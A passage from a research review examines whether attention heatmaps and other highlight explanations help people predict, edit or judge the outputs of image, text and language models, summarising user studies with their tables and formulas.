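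A developer could still game this measure. The error-prone region is often the relevant one, as in the bathroom picture, because a model that misreads an object makes its error there. A map that always covers the relevant region would then score well on both halves of the measure, but it would look the same to users whether the answer was right or wrong. A developer could also use the failure-predicting network to choose what to draw, showing human-like attention for answers it expects to be right and the error map for the rest. This display might help users, but it would show nothing about the VQA model's attention, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heatmap that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. XAITK concedes that the measure cannot replace users' prediction accuracy, which it calls the gold standard.

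### The same pattern in newer models

Ray and colleagues studied one model with a coarse attention map, so a sharper map from a better model might help users more. Research on newer vision-language models suggests otherwise, although it measured attention and did not test users.

*Seeing but Not Believing* separates the layers that Ray and colleagues' map averaged together. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the first layer spreads its attention almost uniformly over the image, while some deep layers concentrate on the region that human annotators marked as evidence, even when the answer is wrong. A map drawn from those deep layers alone would be much cleaner, but it would probably look relevant even more often, and a user who follows the relevance rule would be more confident in wrong answers.

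*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on pictures altered to contradict common knowledge, such as animals with an unusual number of legs and changed flags and car logos. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the altered details, its attention was often on the right ones, but it still gave a wrong or biased count. The paper attributes this to memorised knowledge. *InCue* (2026) finds similar cases in which a model assumes that fire hydrants are red and tablecloths white, and others in which the object is so small that the detail is lost before attention can use it. In both kinds of case, the heatmap highlights the region where a person would look, but the mistake happens in a part of the model's processing that the heatmap does not show.

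Two experiments show that the models tested need the image regions they attend to. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reduced a model's attention weights on the regions relevant to the answer, and the model's accuracy clearly dropped. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, hid the 30% of image patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. But attention to the right region still doesn't show whether an answer is right, just as a teacher who sees a student reading an exam question can't tell whether she will answer it correctly.

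*Mind's Eye* (2026) comes closer to contradicting Ray and colleagues. On visual puzzles with several options, attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly, so a user could learn a limited amount from it. But even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, the models were right only 35.7% of the time. When they were wrong, they attended about equally to the correct option and the one they chose. A user would also need to know the correct option to judge the attention on it, and would then not need the heatmap.

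Better warnings of wrong answers may have to come from other parts of the network. In an example from Mann and colleagues, a model was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar and wrongly answered "no", although its attention formed a single compact patch, the kind that users tend to trust. A simple classifier that read the model's internal vectors flagged the answer as unreliable. On questions about whether an object was present, such classifiers scored a random right answer as more reliable than a random wrong one 96% and 97% of the time for two of the three models and 74% for the third, while scores based on the shape of the attention did so about 50% of the time. Mann and colleagues recommend using these classifiers instead of attention heatmaps to judge whether to trust an answer. They studied small open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and had no human participants, so whether people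 would rely on such a signal to the right degree is still untested.

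## Learning to predict a text classifier from highlighted examples

A highlighted word can reveal a text classifier's answer. Suppose a film review calls the cast "superb" and the plot "dull", and the heatmap colours only "dull". Most readers will guess that the model labelled the review negative. They will usually be right, but they may have learned nothing that would help them with the next review. This problem, known as leakage, inflates scores in any forward simulation test that shows participants the highlights while they predict the model's output.

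Researchers can avoid leakage by showing highlights only during practice and then testing people on plain text, as Hase and Bansal did in one of the two tests in their 2020 study of explanation methods. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues applied this design to film reviews in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020). Attention highlights helped machine learners more than almost any other kind of highlight, but had no detectable benefit for human learners.

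### When highlights give away the answer

The opposite design shows people the highlighted words and little else. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), Treviso and Martins treat explanation as a game between an explainer, which picks a few words from a text, and a listener, who tries to recover the classifier's label from those words. If $C(x_n)$ is the classifier's label for text $n$ and $L(m_n)$ is the label that the listener gives after seeing the chosen words $m_n$, the communication success rate over $N$ texts is the share of matches:

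$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[C(x_n) = L(m_n)\right]$$

Most of the listeners were simple programs, but Treviso and Martins also tested two human annotators on 200 film reviews and 200 pairs of sentences. For the sentence pairs, the classifier judged how the first sentence related to the second, for example whether it supported or contradicted it. The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention, like those in the 2019 dispute. Annotators saw the chosen words in shuffled order, usually five per review or four per sentence pair. For the pairs, they also saw the whole second sentence.

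| Source of the words | Reviews: matched classifier | Reviews: matched true label | Pairs: matched classifier | Pairs: matched true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 89.25% | 88.25% | 72.00% | 82.75% |
| Erasure | 89.25% | 86.25% | 72.50% | 83.50% |
| Gradients | 73.50% | 73.00% | 65.75% | 76.75% |
| Explainer trained with a machine listener | 96.75% | 89.25% | 58.00% | 70.00% |

Attention clearly beat gradients on the reviews. Its tie with erasure is less informative because this version of erasure also relies on attention. It repeatedly blanks the word with the largest attention weight and reruns the classifier.

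The annotators were told to predict each document's label rather than the classifier's answer. On the sentence pairs, when they saw the attention words, they chose the true label about 83% of the time but the classifier's label only 72%. They seem to have used the words to solve the task themselves. Their success on the reviews therefore shows that five highly attended words usually convey a review's sentiment, which is some evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't show that the annotators learned how the classifier works.

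The last row of the table shows an extreme case of leakage. Treviso and Martins trained this explainer together with a machine listener to maximise the pair's success rate. Training them together could produce a meaningless code, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". To discourage this, the researchers barred very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time. On the reviews, the explainer used fewer than three words on average, and people's guesses matched the classifier's label 96.75% of the time but the true label only 89.25%. The words often conveyed the classifier's answer even when it was wrong. On the sentence pairs, the machine listener recovered 93.5% of the classifier's labels and people only 58%, so training may have produced a code despite these precautions.

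A high success rate has limited practical value because most interfaces print the model's answer beside the heatmap. A user who can already see the word "negative" gains nothing from highlights that only reveal that answer.

### What machine students learned from attention

Pruthi and colleagues measure what remains after the highlights are gone. A student, which can be a person or a program, studies a teacher model's answers to a set of texts and then predicts its answers to new ones. If $A$ is the share of new texts on which student and teacher agree, the value of an explanation is

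$$V = A_{\text{with explanations}} - A_{\text{without explanations}}$$

Both students in this comparison take the test on plain text, and explanations appear only in the practice material. An explanation that only encodes the label doesn't help them, because they already see the teacher's label during practice.

The teacher was BERT, a widely used transformer, which classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. The researchers compared seven methods, using each to highlight 10% of the words in a review. One was LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. Another was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real one. The methods often highlighted different words. Attention and LIME shared only 15% of their highlighted words, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

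A program also needs some way of using highlights. In one version, training penalised the student when its own attention differed from the highlights. In the other, the student had to predict the highlighted words as a second task. With the first version and 2,000 practice reviews, a BERT student agreed with the teacher this often:

| Highlights during practice | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
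| None | 92.6% |
| Random words | 92.4% |
| A code for the label | 88.3% |
| LIME | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% |
| Attention | 95.2% |

The code highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. It would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins's game, but here it made the student worse at predicting the classifier.

A student can agree with an accurate teacher just by learning the task. A student that labeled every review correctly would agree with this teacher about 93.5% of the time. To reach 95.2%, the student must also have reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes, which make up at least 1.7 percentage points of the teacher's 6.5% error rate, so it learned something about this particular model. Students could also do this without highlights if they had enough training data. With 8,000 reviews and the second training method, the BERT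 student reached 94.9% without highlights and 96.6% with attention.

Attention ranked first in five of the seven combinations of the four students with the training methods that suited them, and layer conductance, a method related to integrated gradients, ranked first in the other two. Training that works on the student's own attention might give attention an unfair advantage, but attention also ranked first for both BERT students when they had to predict the highlights instead.

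The size of the benefit is less certain than the ranking. BERT students gained between 1.4 and 2.6 points. A recurrent student without attention, given 4,000 practice reviews, gained the most, at seven points. Random highlights raised the same student's score by 4.7 points, so most of its gain may have come from having a second task to learn rather than from what the highlights marked.

### Why the human students showed no gain

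Pruthi and colleagues then tried the design on 30 crowdworkers. Each worker practised on 40 film reviews that came with the model's answer and highlights, and was then tested on 20 others. One group saw attention highlights, one saw LIME highlights and one saw random highlights. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so a worker who classified every review correctly and assumed that the model agreed would score 50%.

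The average scores were 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.14 for attention versus random highlights). All three groups did much better than 50%, perhaps because they learned something about the model during practice, or because reviews that mislead BERT tend to mislead people too. The control group saw random highlights, so the study cannot show how people would have done without highlights.

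The study also could not have detected a gain as small as the machines'. When people are right 70% of the time, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 points on a 20-question test. With ten people in each group, the calculation used for the VQA experiment puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at about 13 points, at least five times the gain that attention gave BERT students. The study therefore doesn't contradict the machine results, but it gives no reason to extend them to people.

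There are good reasons to expect people to learn less than the machine students. In the main comparison, the machine students practised on 1,000 to 8,000 reviews and the workers on 40, which may be too few to reveal a small tendency that becomes clear over thousands. Pruthi and colleagues also suspect that people's preconceptions interfere, particularly when a model's answers differ from the true ones in only a few cases. A worker who already knows how to read a film review has little reason to set that knowledge aside and work out how BERT classifies one. The training procedure also specified exactly how the machine students should use the highlights, while the workers had to decide for themselves what the coloured words meant.

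Machine students can still help researchers choose which explanations to test with people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs on the information that participants in a user study would see, including the explanations at test time. In the three uses they examined, when the programs did significantly better with one explanation than another, people showed a similar gap. But they warn against using a program's accuracy to predict human accuracy, because the program does not share people's cognitive biases. If a program learns nothing from a set of highlights, people probably won't either, but its success shows only that the highlights contain something to learn.

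### Predicting and editing a fake-review detector

People might learn more if they could test their own ideas on the model. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let them do this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, was 87.8% accurate, and a BERT model was 89.8% accurate. People are only about 60% accurate on this task, so they have few firm preconceptions to confuse with the model's rules.

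Participants first guessed the detector's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the detector less confident, without changing the experience described in the review. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff. The detector's answer and confidence updated as they typed. During practice, most groups also saw highlights after making their guess, and the highlights changed with each edit.

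Participants saw one test review without highlights after every two practice reviews, for 20 practice and 10 test reviews in total. This order was chosen because participants in Hase and Bansal's study found it hard to remember during the test what they had learned in practice. The 173 participants in the main study made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the detector's response to about 225 different texts.

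| Detector | Help during practice | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence at test (points) | Answers changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Word weights of a linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
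| BERT | The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the highlights came from attention weights, so the study doesn't show how an attention heatmap would have compared.

No form of help significantly improved people's guesses. In fact, the guesses look like those of someone who knows nothing about the detector. Suppose a person judges reviews correctly with probability $p$, the detector does so with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

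$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $a = 0.898$, someone who ignored the detector and guessed whether each review was fake would match BERT about 58% of the time, close to what most groups achieved.

The editing results were better. The last group in the table saw highlights based on a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, along with the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class. In the test, without either aid, they reduced BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who had practised without help. After adjusting for differences between the sets of test reviews, Arora and colleagues estimate the benefit at 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 to 19.9.

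The benefit for the linear detector is doubtful. Arora and colleagues describe the three-point difference in confidence as significant at the 5% level, but their adjusted estimate is 2.9 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0. Integrated gradients helped people edit reviews while the highlights were visible, lowering confidence by 16.5 points compared with 10.7 without help. Almost all of this advantage disappeared at test. The highlights apparently showed people which words to change in the review in front of them but taught them little that applied to other reviews.

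Editing is easier than predicting because it requires less knowledge. Suppose a linear detector's weights for the words in a review add up to 2.0 in favour of "fake", giving a confidence of 88%. If "family" contributes 0.7, deleting it lowers the confidence to 79%. A person can make this edit knowing only that "family" counts towards "fake", but to predict the detector's answer they would also need to know roughly what the weights of all the other words add up to.

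This may also explain why the list of cue words was so effective. A highlight shows what mattered in one review, so users must work out which words matter generally. The list gave them that information directly. About one in five edits used a word from the list, even at test, when users could no longer see it.

Participants paid attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67.2% of their first substitutions fell on the most highlighted fifth of the words, the highest share of any method. But edits to words highlighted by LIME contributed less to lowering the detector's confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator. How closely people follow highlights therefore seems to be a poor measure of how much the highlights help them.

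### Learning the task from a model

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used a model's highlights to teach people the task itself, which was recognising fake hotel reviews. Participants were scored on the share of reviews they classified correctly, regardless of the model's answer. Copying the model's mistakes would therefore lower their scores, although it would raise them in Pruthi and colleagues' test.

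The title refers to one of the patterns in the data, in which people who invent a stay at a Chicago hotel tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. In the tutorials, participants classified ten example reviews. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the model's answer and its ten most important words. Other groups read guidelines, for example that genuine reviews include more about the layout of a room.

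In the first experiment, 480 people took a test without highlights. Accuracy was about 60% after each of the tutorials, higher than without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. In interviews, 7 of the 12 participants who had studied algorithmically chosen examples relied on memorised words or patterns. All 12 were confused about why the model associated the words with fake or genuine reviews.

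In a second experiment, participants still had help during the test. Highlighting words in a single colour made no significant difference (p = 0.67), but using red for words that suggested a fake review and green for words that suggested a genuine one raised accuracy to about 70%. Showing the model's answer as well did not significantly improve on this, as one would expect if the colours had already revealed the answer, since the model probably called a review fake if it was full of dark red words. The model was right 86.3% of the time, so participants could score well by copying its answers without learning to recognise fake reviews.

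The third experiment compared attention directly with other methods. It assigned 480 people to six groups, which saw words chosen by a linear model's weights, by BERT's attention or by LIME applied to BERT, with or without a tutorial. Participants were most accurate with the linear model's words, followed by LIME's and then attention's (p < 0.001 for each comparison), although BERT was the more accurate model, at 90.9%. Tutorials improved participants' accuracy for every kind of highlight.

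Attention may have come last more because of its colouring than because of the words it selected. Attention weights are never negative, so its highlights had to be a single colour, while the other two methods used red and green. The second experiment had shown that this difference matters a great deal even when the words come from the same model. A study could separate the two effects by showing LIME's words in a single colour, or by colouring the words attention selects according to their direction in another method. The result is strong evidence that an ordinary attention heatmap helps less with this task than a two-colour display, but weak evidence that attention selects worse words.

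It also reveals little about what people can learn from attention and still use without highlights, because all six groups saw highlights during the test and the attention tutorial was never tested alone. Lai and colleagues found attention the least helpful of three methods for people doing a task, while Pruthi and colleagues found it the most helpful of seven for programs learning to imitate a model. These findings don't conflict, because the experiments differed in the learner, the goal and whether the highlights remained visible.

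### How the test affects the ranking

The best method depends on the test, even for the same model and highlights. Pruthi and colleagues also scored their seven methods on two common automatic measures of how the model's output changes after deleting the highlighted words or keeping only those words. LIME came first on both, although it was among the least useful methods for their students. Attention came second on one measure and third on the other.

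*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar dependence with newer language models. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. The judges were language models, mainly GPT-5-mini, rather than people. A judge saw a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer.

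Some explanations came from an attribution method that changes parts of the input and records the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth turned its results into sentences that named the most important part of the passage. They compared these with reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
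|---|---|---|---|
| Most important single word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's written reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The large gain from quoting a sentence may partly be a new form of leakage. The prompts printed in the paper give the judge the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge new text, which may contain the answer to the second question. Quoting randomly chosen sentences raised the judge's score for Llama 3 by 4.5 points, which supports this suspicion. Quoting the most important sentence helped considerably more, so the attribution method also contributed to the gain.

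Hong and Roth then used a version of Pruthi and colleagues' design, training a smaller model on each model's answers with or without the explanations. The two tests broadly agreed about written reasoning, but for attribution-based explanations, their gains were only weakly or even negatively correlated. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain from the most important sentence for Llama 3 fell from 16.9 points to 3.9.

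Hong and Roth left out attention-based methods, partly because there is no standard way to apply them to models that write free text and partly because their faithfulness is still debated. The evidence for ranking attention first among the methods Pruthi and colleagues compared therefore still comes from students that imitated a film-review classifier.

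## Catching model errors in toxic comments, fake news and question answering

In the experiments with film and hotel reviews, people mostly tried to learn how a model behaves, but in everyday use they usually see the model's output and must decide whether to rely on it. Highlighted words could help if they showed when the model had relied on the wrong evidence. But the output itself also influences people, so an experiment needs to separate its effect from that of the highlights. In the studies of toxic comments, fake news and question answering below, highlights sometimes changed how much people relied on a model, but none shows that highlights made people better at telling the model's right outputs from its wrong ones.

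### Toxic comments

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) separated the effect of showing a model's prediction from the effect of highlighting words in the comment. Some participants saw only the prediction, some only the highlights, some both and some neither.

Whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers first asked 108 online workers to judge 96 comments from Wikipedia, with 54 workers per comment. Another 480 workers then guessed what share of those 54 had called each comment toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Each worker guessed for 48 comments and earned five cents per correct guess.

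The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong. The model picked the right band for only 37.5% of the comments, so people could not do well by deferring to it.

The highlights came from hard attention, which does not use the kind of attention weights described earlier. One recurrent network selects words from the comment, and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. Each word is either selected or not, so the highlights had a single shade of red. The highlights are more faithful than most heatmaps in one respect, because the second network never receives the words that are left out. The model tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless.

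With 80 people in each group, the results were:

| Prediction shown | Words highlighted | Right band | Same band as the model | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| No | Yes | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Yes | No | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

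(Carton and colleagues call the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. In each row they add up with accuracy to about 100%, so they appear to be the shares of all guesses that were too low and too high.)

Seeing the model's prediction made people agree with it about ten percentage points more often (p < 0.001), whether or not it was right. This raised their accuracy on comments the model got right and lowered it on those it got wrong, with no significant change overall. Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither agreement nor accuracy.

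One can work out from the table how people did when the model was wrong. Let $H$ be people's accuracy, $A$ their agreement with the model and $\pi$ the model's accuracy. When the model is right, agreeing with it and being accurate are the same thing, so any difference between $H$ and $A$ comes from the comments it got wrong. If people choose the right band for a share $c$ of those comments and the model's wrong band for a share $w$, then

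$$H - A = (1-\pi)(c - w)$$

Without help, people chose the right band about 18 percentage points more often than the model's wrong one. When they saw the model's prediction, they chose the two about equally often, and highlights did not restore the difference.

The highlights led people who saw no prediction to make more guesses that were too low (p = 0.004) and fewer that were too high (p = 0.034). Carton and colleagues suggest that people focused on the red words and overlooked toxic language elsewhere in the comment. This fits the model's errors, which were too low much more often than too high. When people saw the prediction, highlights made them less likely to agree that a comment was toxic and more likely to agree that it was not. People apparently questioned the evidence they were shown but were reassured when they saw none, and neither response depended on whether the model was right.

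The clearest benefit of the highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed people by 1.7 seconds per comment, probably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed this delay (p = 0.032). The faster responses may not be an improvement if people skipped thinking through their disagreements with the model. The researchers suggest that it may sometimes be better to leave the highlights out so that users have to do this.

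Two further groups saw the prediction with different highlights. One saw only the most toxic passage highlighted, and the other saw highlights on words that a much simpler model associates with toxicity regardless of context. Neither group differed significantly from the group with full highlights. But this was a weak comparison between methods, because the model had predicted "not toxic" for about half of the comments, and all three versions highlighted little or nothing in those comments.

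The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. Highlights may also be of little use for this task. Most readers can find the insult in a comment without help, but it is harder to guess how many other people would call the comment toxic, and highlighting the insult doesn't show that.

### A fake-news assistant that people distrusted

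Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, used attention weights. Participants read a queue of headlines, each with a list of related articles, and had to share 12 stories they believed to be true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half of the stories were fake, and the researchers arranged the queue so that the AI assistant was correct on 75% of the stories.

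The assistant combined four models and averaged their results. Two of them supplied a heatmap that coloured keywords in the headline and the related articles by attention weight. Other explanations included a bar chart of how much each article mattered, the three most important sentences in an article, and a chart comparing the influence of the headline, the article's text and its source. The choice of sentences and the bar chart also relied on attention, but to whole sentences and articles rather than words.

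The researchers recruited 220 people, divided them equally among five groups and kept the data of 201. One group had no assistant. The others saw the assistant's prediction and confidence, either alone or with the keyword heatmap, the other explanations, or all the explanations together. Afterwards, participants estimated how accurate the assistant had been:

| Shown with the prediction | Estimated accuracy of the assistant | Agreement with the assistant |
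|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 53.05% | about 70% |
| Keyword heatmap | 45.55% | 51% |
| Article, sentence and source explanations | 58.70% | about 70% |
| All explanations | 50.38% | about 70% |

Agreement was much lower with the keyword heatmap than in any other group (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In written comments, 63.5% of the people who saw the heatmap mentioned keywords when describing how the assistant reasoned, compared with 17.9% of those who saw only the prediction. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people avoid overtrust, because people saw that the assistant relied on isolated words, found this unconvincing and trusted it less.

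The estimates in the table make this hard to accept. The assistant was right 75% of the time, but every group's estimate was much lower. The heatmap group's was the furthest off, at 29 points too low. On this measure, people already trusted the assistant too little, and the heatmap seems to have made this worse.

Lower agreement would still be useful if people had mainly stopped accepting wrong predictions. Mohseni and colleagues report agreement for right and wrong predictions combined, so their results can't show whether this happened. If acceptance had instead fallen from 70% to 51% for both right and wrong predictions, people would have correctly accepted or rejected 50.5% of a 75%-accurate assistant's predictions, down from 60%.

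Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from participants who never looked at the predictions, rather than from distrust. Each prediction stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and the agreement score seems to count only predictions that the participant had opened. Participants opened predictions less often with the keyword heatmap than with all the explanations together (p = 0.034).

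There is also little sign that the heatmap helped people understand the assistant better. For the last four stories, participants predicted the assistant's answer before seeing it. Those with the keyword heatmap were right 54.65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse than people who saw only the prediction, though not significantly. Those with all the explanations were right 62.20% of the time. If the displayed prediction came from all four models, people who concluded that the assistant only looked at keywords were also partly mistaken, because one of the models took the source of each article into account. In the published version, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2021) write more cautiously that people adjusted their trust to "their perceptions of model limitations".

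Of the stories that people shared, 68.4% were true without an assistant, compared with 75.05% with the assistant and all its explanations (p = 0.05). The explanations brought no significant gain over the prediction alone, so the prediction may account for most of the improvement. *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023), which describes an experiment with 40 people, also reports that a detector's predictions can help people distinguish real from fake news. But the paper adds that an incorrect warning may be worse than no warning, because people tended to follow the detector.

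### Human and machine highlights for question answering

The keyword heatmap looked unconvincing, and people relied on the assistant less. Better-looking highlights might therefore lead people to accept wrong answers. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) tested this possibility by comparing highlights chosen by people with highlights calculated from a model.

The model, BERT, answered questions about short passages by picking out part of the text. For example, when asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, it answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", although the passage gives the title as "Khagan". Each of the 136 participants saw eight questions, each with its passage and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

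The researchers avoided attention weights because of the dispute over their reliability. They calculated one set of highlights with integrated gradients and another with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the model's output back through its layers and divides the credit among the words. The human highlights came from 40 other people, who had marked the text that justified their own answers. They marked about 15 words on average, so the researchers limited the machine highlights to 15 words as well. Another group saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, and a no-explanation baseline group saw no highlights. (The remaining groups saw written explanations, or a baseline for them, with a different set of questions.)

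Participants found the human highlights much more helpful than the machine ones, rating them 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also judged answers faster with the human highlights than with integrated gradients. But highlighting only the answer did about as well in both helpfulness and speed, so people may have mainly valued being shown where to look.

Their accuracy tells a different story:

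| Highlights | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 36% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% | 33% |
| Relevance propagation | 72.5% | 50% |
| Answer only | 71.7% | 51% |
| Human | 71.9% | 51% |

The last column is a rough estimate. Across the whole study, people rejected 29 of 544 right answers (5.3%) and accepted 261 of 544 wrong ones. The estimate assumes that each group rejected right answers at the overall rate of 5.3%, and counts the rest of the group's mistakes as wrong answers that it accepted.

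The highlights that looked least helpful therefore went with the best judgements. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people who found integrated gradients confusing read the passage more carefully. But the differences in accuracy between these groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and most groups had only 15 people. Human and machine highlights are also hard to compare because the human highlights for wrong answers had to come from people who had answered wrongly themselves. The group shown human highlights therefore judged different wrong answers from the other groups, and people's mistakes may be more convincing than BERT's regardless of the highlights. The answer-only group is a fairer comparison because it saw BERT's answers, and it too was less accurate than the integrated-gradients group.

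People who trusted the model more made fewer correct judgements (r = −0.38), as did people who rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.26). About 90% of all mistakes consisted of accepting a wrong answer, so people who liked the explanations accepted more wrong answers. These correlations don't show that the explanations caused the mistakes. Someone who has already decided that an answer is right will probably find its explanation helpful. And because half of the answers were wrong, a generally trusting person would score badly with or without highlights.

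The study gives some reason to suspect that convincing highlights lead people to accept wrong answers, but it does not establish that they do. Because everyone saw the model's answer, the study also can't show how much the answer itself influenced people. The comparison with the no-explanation baseline tests only the highlights, and none of them brought a significant improvement.

### Highlights beside language models' answers

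Two later experiments, neither of which used attention weights, report separately how much participants relied on right and wrong answers. Both used free-text answers from language models, and their comparison groups saw the same answers without the colours.

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to repeat the question with its key facts tagged, then tag the same facts in the answer. The interface displayed the tagged facts in matching colours. The model writes these highlights as part of its text, so they are not measurements of its inner workings. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes for each.

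Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested a heatmap that shaded a word darker red when the model had given it a lower probability as it wrote the answer. The 192 participants answered difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and could also follow links or search the web. One group of 48 saw the heatmap, another 48 saw the answers without any marking, and the other two groups saw other displays of uncertainty.

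| Study | Highlights | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | 78.8% | 27.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | 84.5% | 45.2% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Yes | 88.6% | 57.3% |

In the medical experiment, acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by almost the same amount with the heatmap, about six points. This is the across-the-board shift from the invented example at the start, so people's accuracy did not improve (65.7% without the heatmap and 64.8% with it). Overall agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0%, but this only just reached statistical significance and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

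Surprisingly, showing the model's uncertainty made people agree with it more. One explanation is that most words in an answer are not dark red, and people take the unmarked words as certain. Similarly, comments without highlights reassured people in the toxicity experiment. Such reassurance is risky because language models often give high probabilities to the words of a wrong answer.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, acceptance rose with highlights by 5.7 points for right answers and 17.4 points for wrong ones, so students who saw highlights were less able to tell the two apart. If the groups were about equal in size, the published standard deviations put the first increase at less than one standard error, which could easily be chance, and the second at about 2.6 standard errors, which is probably real. Students with highlights also spent about a quarter less time per answer, 47 seconds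 instead of 62. The highlights may have led them to check that the coloured facts matched the question, and those facts can match even when the reasoning between them is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more often than the half-and-half mix in their test, and estimate that highlights would improve users' accuracy on realistic sets of questions. If a model is right with probability $\pi$, the change in users' accuracy, in percentage points, is

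$$5.7\pi - 17.4(1-\pi)$$

Highlights improve users' overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights would raise users' accuracy from about 78% to 82%, but users who accepted every answer without reading it would reach 90%. People check answers to find the model's errors, and highlights raised the share of errors they missed from 28% to 45%.

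None of the experiments on these three tasks included a control group with randomly placed highlights. Only Mohseni and colleagues tested attention weights, and they did not separate right predictions from wrong ones. So no one has yet tested whether an attention heatmap beside a language model's answer would make people more selective.

Showing people the evidence may be more useful than highlighting the text a model weighted most heavily. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that a model had extracted from documents. Some had only the full document, some also had passages found by keyword search, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People given passages worked faster than those with only the full document, at about the same quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much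 and became less accurate. An explanation lets readers accept a verdict without deciding for themselves whether the text supports the answer, which they still have to do when given a passage.

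## Heatmaps against other explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier gives each picture a single label, such as the species of a bird. Researchers can explain the label with a heatmap, by showing similar pictures, by naming the visual concepts that counted towards it, or by showing how the picture would have to change to get a different label. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, compared five kinds of heatmap with three other explanations. The heatmaps did not significantly improve people's judgements of when the classifier would be right, and two of the other explanations did better. Other experiments also found explanations that beat heatmaps, but heatmaps helped with some tasks.

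### Trust in a bird classifier

Akula and Zhu recruited 180 psychology students with no background in computer vision and divided them at random into nine groups of about 20. The classifier, VGG-16, labelled photographs of birds. The baseline group saw several photographs with the classifier's labels, and each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation. The students then judged which images the classifier would label correctly.

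Two measures describe these judgements. Justified positive trust (JPT) is the share of correctly labelled images on which a person expected the classifier to succeed. Justified negative trust (JNT) is the share of wrongly labelled images on which the person expected it to fail. If a person expects success on a share $p$ of the first set and a share $q$ of the second, then
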